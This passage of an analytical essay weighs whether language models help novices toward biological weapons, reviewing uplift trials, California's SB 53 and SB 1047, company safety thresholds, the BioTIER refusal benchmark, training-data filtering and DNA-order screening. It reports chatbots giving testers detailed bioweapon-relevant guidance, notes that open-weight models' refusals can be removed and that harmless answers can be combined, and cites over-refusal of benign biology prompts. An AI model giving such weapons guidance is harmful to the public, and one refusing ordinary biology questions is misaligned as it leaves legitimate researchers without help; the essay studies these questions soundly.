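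Some newer tests are closer to daily practice. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because the tidy images in published papers may leave out the ambiguity of real experiments. These tasks still measure how well agents interpret results rather than whether they can produce them. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) scores plans for a common laboratory technique with the help of a simulator, and lists as a limitation that it doesn't measure whether models improve results in the laboratory.

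According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). To check its grading, the institute also had a selection of model-written protocols tested in a laboratory. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported this increase in odds as "almost five times more likely", which confuses odds with probability. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54%, or 2.7 times the probability. The article also quotes the institute's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM". This is evidence against the claim that novices can't do such work at all, but it doesn't measure uplift without a success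 rate for people who had no model.

### The Active Site trial

The best evidence on the fourth premise comes from a trial in which beginners did the laboratory work themselves, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. It randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, so refusals were less likely than in RAND's planning exercise to hide what the models could do.

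Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together simulated making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they produced was harmless. Staff gave them safety training and a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find out how to do the work and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The people judging the samples did not know which group had produced them.

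The main measure was completion of all three core tasks, which four participants with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) achieved. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a P value of 0.759. Participants with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in keeping cells alive in culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5% (P = 0.025). These were one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit. Two-sided tests would give P values roughly twice as large.

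Only nine of the 153 people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% would finish without models and 40.4% with them, and surveyed experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. About 31 people in the model group would have finished at 40.4%, and about 21 at 27%. Only four did, so the trial is strong evidence against effects as large as people expected, but it can't exclude a smaller one. The researchers calculated that a trial with so low a success rate had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it could easily have missed a real doubling or a moderate negative effect.

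Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together and estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the core tasks by coincidence.) They did this after seeing how low the completion rates were, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. They also found that, for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, more people in the model group reached the step, but this too deserves less weight. Still, most of these results favor the model group. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, though it is much smaller than the gain that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer-based tasks.

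Participants' opinions were consistent with these results. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show how to perform the physical steps. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models helped less, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing something. Participants who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least.

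The results are also some evidence against the tacit-knowledge objection. Over half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive, which researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor, and five people completed all the core tasks without a teacher or a model. But the trial left out much of what a real project requires. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous process.

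Hong and colleagues class two earlier studies as pilots, with ten participants or fewer, and both were too small to support firm conclusions. Anthropic's 2024 study had eight participants and found no uplift, though the novices were surprisingly capable. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers asked Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a small protein, using either a reasoning model or only the internet.

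### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Many readers took the Active Site result as proof that hands-on skill was the barrier. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked this against the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. With colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, they looked at a task in which participants first had to choose the right components and method, which required only information, and then do the assembly by hand.

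The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right components. Only 12 finished the task, a success rate of 21% for the manual part. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong components and, according to their notebooks, then used the wrong ones. In the new count, only 29 people had both the right components and a workable method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate to 12 out of 29, or 41%.

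The 41% may overstate how well beginners in general would do, since people who chose correctly were probably abler or more careful than the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues present it only as a possible upper figure. Still, 31 of the 60 people who requested materials went wrong before their manual skill could affect the result. This supports the fourth premise, because guidance was a bottleneck in this task, and it also explains why models that gave bad guidance produced so little uplift. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect trials with newer models to show larger gains, which is reasonable, but correcting the advice in an old transcript doesn't show what the person would have done next.

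### How a physical bottleneck limits the gain

Suppose the project with 20 independent judgments also has a physical step at which only 5% of people succeed, with or without a model. Better guidance raised the chance of getting every judgment right from about 12% to 54%. Multiplying both figures by 0.05 gives the overall chance of success, which is 0.6% without the model and 2.7% with it, and could not exceed 5% even with perfect guidance. The model still makes success about four and a half times as likely, but the absolute gain shrinks from 42 percentage points to about two.

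Both sides can therefore quote a correct number from the same calculation, though the ratio alone makes the model sound alarming and the 2.7% alone makes it sound harmless. Which number matters more depends on how many people try and how bad a single success would be.

The calculation assumes that guidance has no effect on the physical step, which may be wrong. A model may help a user see what went wrong at the bench, which would raise the 5% chance of success. Good advice may also save time for more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success. But the calculation can also overstate the relative gain if the few people with good bench skills already have good judgment, because the model then mostly helps people who will fail anyway.

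Automation could reduce the need for practical skill more directly than guidance does. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the instruments. A user of such a system needs less practical skill, but AutoDNA still relied on skilled people to build and configure the laboratory, prepare its supplies and step in when equipment failed. Its demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells.

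## How companies and lawmakers use the argument

Even if language models raise the risk of biological misuse, restricting them is justified only if the restriction would lower that risk without doing too much harm. A restriction may stop very few attackers, because they have other sources of help, or it may burden so many legitimate users that the harm outweighs the benefit.

### California's two exemptions

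California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. It does not ban any models. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

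California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a biological weapon. The definition excludes risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model).

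Suppose a model draws on 12 public papers that disagree, works out which to trust, and explains the result to a beginner. If "information" in SB 53 means the individual facts, the exclusion applies because all of them are public. If it means the finished explanation, the exclusion does not apply unless a public source contains something similar. The second reading seems better, because the words about form would be pointless if the facts only had to be public somewhere. It also fits the phrase "expert-level assistance", which concerns the help a person receives rather than whether the facts are secret. On this reading, which is close to Quist's view of compilations, the exclusion covers a model that repeats a handbook but not one that evaluates and combines sources as a handbook's editor would.

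The statute doesn't define "substantially similar", and some cases are hard to decide. A simplified version of a public paper, for example, has the same content, but some readers who couldn't use the original can use it. Developers also set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk, so a company could adopt the first reading and leave tailored synthesis out of its assessments.

An earlier California bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), exempted harms from information "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model (roughly, one that cost more than $100 million to train). A comment on the LessWrong post *My takes on SB 1047* pointed out that a developer could still be liable for public information that an ordinary person could not get, although supporters often said that the bill exempted public information. The bill's wording suits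 an argument about novices better than SB 53's does, but it leaves open whether a paper is accessible to someone who can download it but not understand it.

On a natural reading, the two exemptions would treat four kinds of output as follows.

| Model output | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| A passage copied from a popular encyclopedia | Exempt | Exempt |
| A passage copied from a public specialist paper that few laypeople could find or follow | Exempt | Possibly not exempt |
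| A beginner's explanation that reconciles many papers | Probably not exempt | Unclear |
| Information otherwise available only from a smaller general-purpose AI model | Not exempt | Possibly exempt |

The last row matters because under SB 53 a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to another company's chatbot. SB 1047 ruled out only covered models as sources, so a developer might have been able to point to a cheaper model that wasn't covered and gave the same answer.

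SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. This makes it easier to argue that the law's burden is acceptable but harder to argue that the law is beneficial, since publishing an assessment does not by itself stop an attacker.

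SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). The overview also describes a September order in which Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification. New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could still override these state laws, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one such proposal in June. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed federal reporting duties for models that could substantially lower the barriers to biological weapons for non-experts, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

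### Thresholds and access at the companies

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. The framework defines novices as people with a basic relevant technical background, so they know more than the humanities graduates in Zhang and colleagues' study.

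The baseline date matters because it falls before ChatGPT's release in 2022. A fixed baseline measures what AI has added since that date, whereas a strict measure of marginal risk would count rival models among the tools people already have. Under that moving baseline, ten companies could each release a slightly better model and truthfully report that it had added almost nothing. The fixed baseline prevents this, but the framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI's requirements can therefore still depend on what its rivals release.

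In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make biological weapons. The protections included automatic filters for a narrow class of weapons-related exchanges and tighter security against theft of the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains that Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these protections, but could no longer rule it out. In Anthropic's planning trial, the model had helped participants substantially, but none produced a workable plan, so the trial did not settle whether the model was dangerous.

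Precaution is reasonable when too little restriction could kill many people and too much would mostly inconvenience users. The company still has to estimate both harms, and the restriction can become permanent if no result would persuade the company to lift it.

Other developers have also taken precautions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind did so for Gemini 3 Pro, although it had judged the model to be below its critical level. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having reached its "High" threshold.

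When a model refuses under these measures, the user loses its help with finding, reconciling and explaining papers, but the papers remain available. Restricting a model can therefore make sense even though nobody can withdraw the literature. But the restriction does little against an expert, who can compile the information without the model.

Anthropic's releases of November 2026 take this further by giving different people different versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is generally available and has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical research organizations can apply for Mythos. The arrangement resembles a security clearance system, in which access depends on who the reader is as well as what the document contains. Anthropic can check that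 an applicant works at a real laboratory, but it can't easily check what everyone there intends.

### "It was all public"

In April 2026 the New York Times reported on transcripts from biosecurity experts who test chatbots for AI companies. According to SFist, a San Francisco news site, several widely available chatbots had given the experts detailed guidance relevant to biological weapons. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one had answered "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Sandbrink had identified this ability in 2023 as an advantage over search engines. Relman thought the safeguards the company later added were insufficient.

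Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm. The aggregation argument starts from the premise that the information is public, so the first point does not rebut it. That point is also in tension with OpenAI's and Anthropic's own thresholds, which depend on how much a model helps someone, not on whether the information is secret.

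The second part would be a good answer if it were true, because it in effect denies that guidance is a bottleneck. The transcripts can't show whether it is true, because there was no comparison group and the people reading them were experts who could recognize a good answer and fill in what was missing. SFist adds that experts still believe an attack would take significant expertise beyond a chatbot's instructions. The transcripts are therefore evidence that safeguards failed, but only weak evidence of uplift.

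### Removing the facts from the model

A developer could also try to keep dangerous facts out of the model. *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein and colleagues (2024), tested whether a model can work out a fact that none of its training documents states. In one experiment, the researchers gave a city a code number instead of a name and further trained a model on statements of its distance from well-known cities. No statement named the hidden city. No single distance is enough to locate the city, though in principle distances from three suitably placed cities are. The model identified the city as Paris and could use that fact to answer other questions about it.

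When the researchers questioned it, the model did this without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning, so it had combined the clues during training. This is a harmless example of the mosaic theory, and it means that deleting every document that states a fact may not stop a model from learning it. But the clues in this experiment were clean and consistent and together determined a single answer, which is seldom true of laboratory guidance. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

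*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues (2025), tested filtering by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text from which automatic filters had removed material related to biological threats. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Further training, with up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, largely failed to teach them the missing material. This resistance is valuable for open-weight models because users can alter them to remove trained refusals.

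The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it. This seriously limits filtering as a response to the aggregation argument, because a model that can search the internet doesn't need to remember the facts it assembles. Filtering therefore works better against recalling facts than against combining them. It is probably most useful for know-how that is hard to find elsewhere, and least useful for the easily found public facts with which the argument begins.

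Later work treats filtering as one of several safeguards. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) compares proposed measures by feasibility and likely effect. It prioritizes seven strategies, including ways to remove information from models and better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment. Marshall and colleagues recommend removing only the most dangerous material, a tiny part of biology, from training data.

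### Where does the argument stop?

Almost any fact in biology could be a piece of something dangerous. A lesson on how cells grow helps medical students and might also help an attacker. If contributing a piece were enough to justify a restriction, the argument would justify restricting most of biology. Pozen made much the same objection to the mosaic theory in secrecy law.

Proponents can answer that the argument concerns what the model adds, and only where the result bears on serious harm. This narrows the claim, but a developer still has to decide which questions a model should refuse. BioTIER, which SecureBio released in July 2026, is the most detailed public attempt to draw that line. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 prompts in three sets:

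- 249 prompts concern the narrow set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe. Marshall and colleagues think models should refuse these for practically everyone.
- 149 concern research with both beneficial and harmful uses, which they would open to verified scientists.
- 144 concern benign biology, including harmless questions about risky subjects, which models should always answer.

Marshall and colleagues tested each prompt ten times on each of 52 models. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the risky prompts. Most models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the largest share of risky prompts, answered only 76.3%. The benign set deliberately includes borderline questions, so this result overstates how often the model refuses ordinary biology questions. The trade-off between refusing risky prompts and answering benign ones can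 also change. Between May and July, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the risky prompts to refusing 73.5%, while the share of benign prompts it answered barely changed.

Even a small error rate can affect many people. Suppose one biology question in 100,000 is dangerous, and a filter wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones. It will refuse about 1,000 harmless questions for every dangerous one it stops. This may be worthwhile if each refusal delays a student by a minute. It is much less worthwhile if the filter repeatedly refuses the few virologists who are developing a vaccine, whose questions look most like an attacker's.

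BioTIER limits how far the argument extends, but that limit depends on experts' judgment, as Marshall and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody has run a trial for each topic to see whether answers about it help novices, and doing so would be slow and expensive. The benchmark also records whether a model answered, but not whether the answer was correct or useful. It tests only single prompts, although harmless-looking answers to separate requests can also be combined into something dangerous.

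### Open models and physical controls

One company's restraint achieves less if people can get the same help elsewhere. In Marshall and colleagues' tests, the most cautious open-weight model refused 47.1% of the risky prompts, about half the rate of the most cautious closed models. Only 10 of the 398 risky prompts were consistently refused by all 52 models. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, since a weak model's wrong answer counts the same as a strong model's right one, and open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. But open-weight models are improving, so the protection from one company's safeguards may be mostly temporary.

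Physical controls apply regardless of where someone got guidance. The best-known proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) describes a mandatory scheme in which suppliers would verify customers, keep records, and check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. The chief executives of the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening in June 2026. This was also convenient for them because most of the work would fall on another industry.

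American screening has gaps. Harvard's Belfer Center notes that existing federal frameworks do not bind all private suppliers. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists will not be enough once novel organisms become easy to design. Guerra calls screening necessary but not sufficient, partly because some attackers would not need a commercial supplier.

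In the earlier invented example, an attacker's overall chance of success was 2.7% with a model and 0.6% without one. If a company blocks its model but half of all attackers switch to an equally good one, the average chance falls to about 1.7%. A materials check that stops half of all attempts, whatever guidance the attackers used, lowers the chance from 2.7% to about 1.4%. Both measures together lower it to about 0.8%. With these numbers, the materials check alone does slightly better than the model block alone, but the model block would do better if fewer attackers could switch models or the check missed more orders. The calculation assumes that people who evade one control are no more likely than others to evade the second, which is doubtful for a skilled attacker.

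RAND reached a similar view in an August 2026 report, with Guerra as lead author. The report proposes nine measures. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) groups them by aim: limiting access to information, limiting access to materials, detecting misuse, and deterring attacks. RAND included rapid response to outbreaks under deterrence because an attack that will probably fail is less tempting. Guerra told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" and acknowledged that some restrictions could slow science. She proposed tiered access to the most sensitive data so that legitimate researchers could still use it.

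The value of restricting a model depends on whom it is meant to stop. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) explains that RAND considered six types of attacker, and only disasters roughly ten times the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training, but it mostly won't stop a state, which has its own experts and has to be deterred instead. The aggregation argument therefore best supports safeguards against novices and offers very little support for restrictions aimed at governments. Several of the nine measures would also be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build.

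One RAND proposal uses the mosaic theory for defence. AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies would pool their warning signs, because signs that each would dismiss as noise might form a pattern when combined. Investigators would then face Pozen's problem too, since almost any question or purchase can look suspicious next to some other one.
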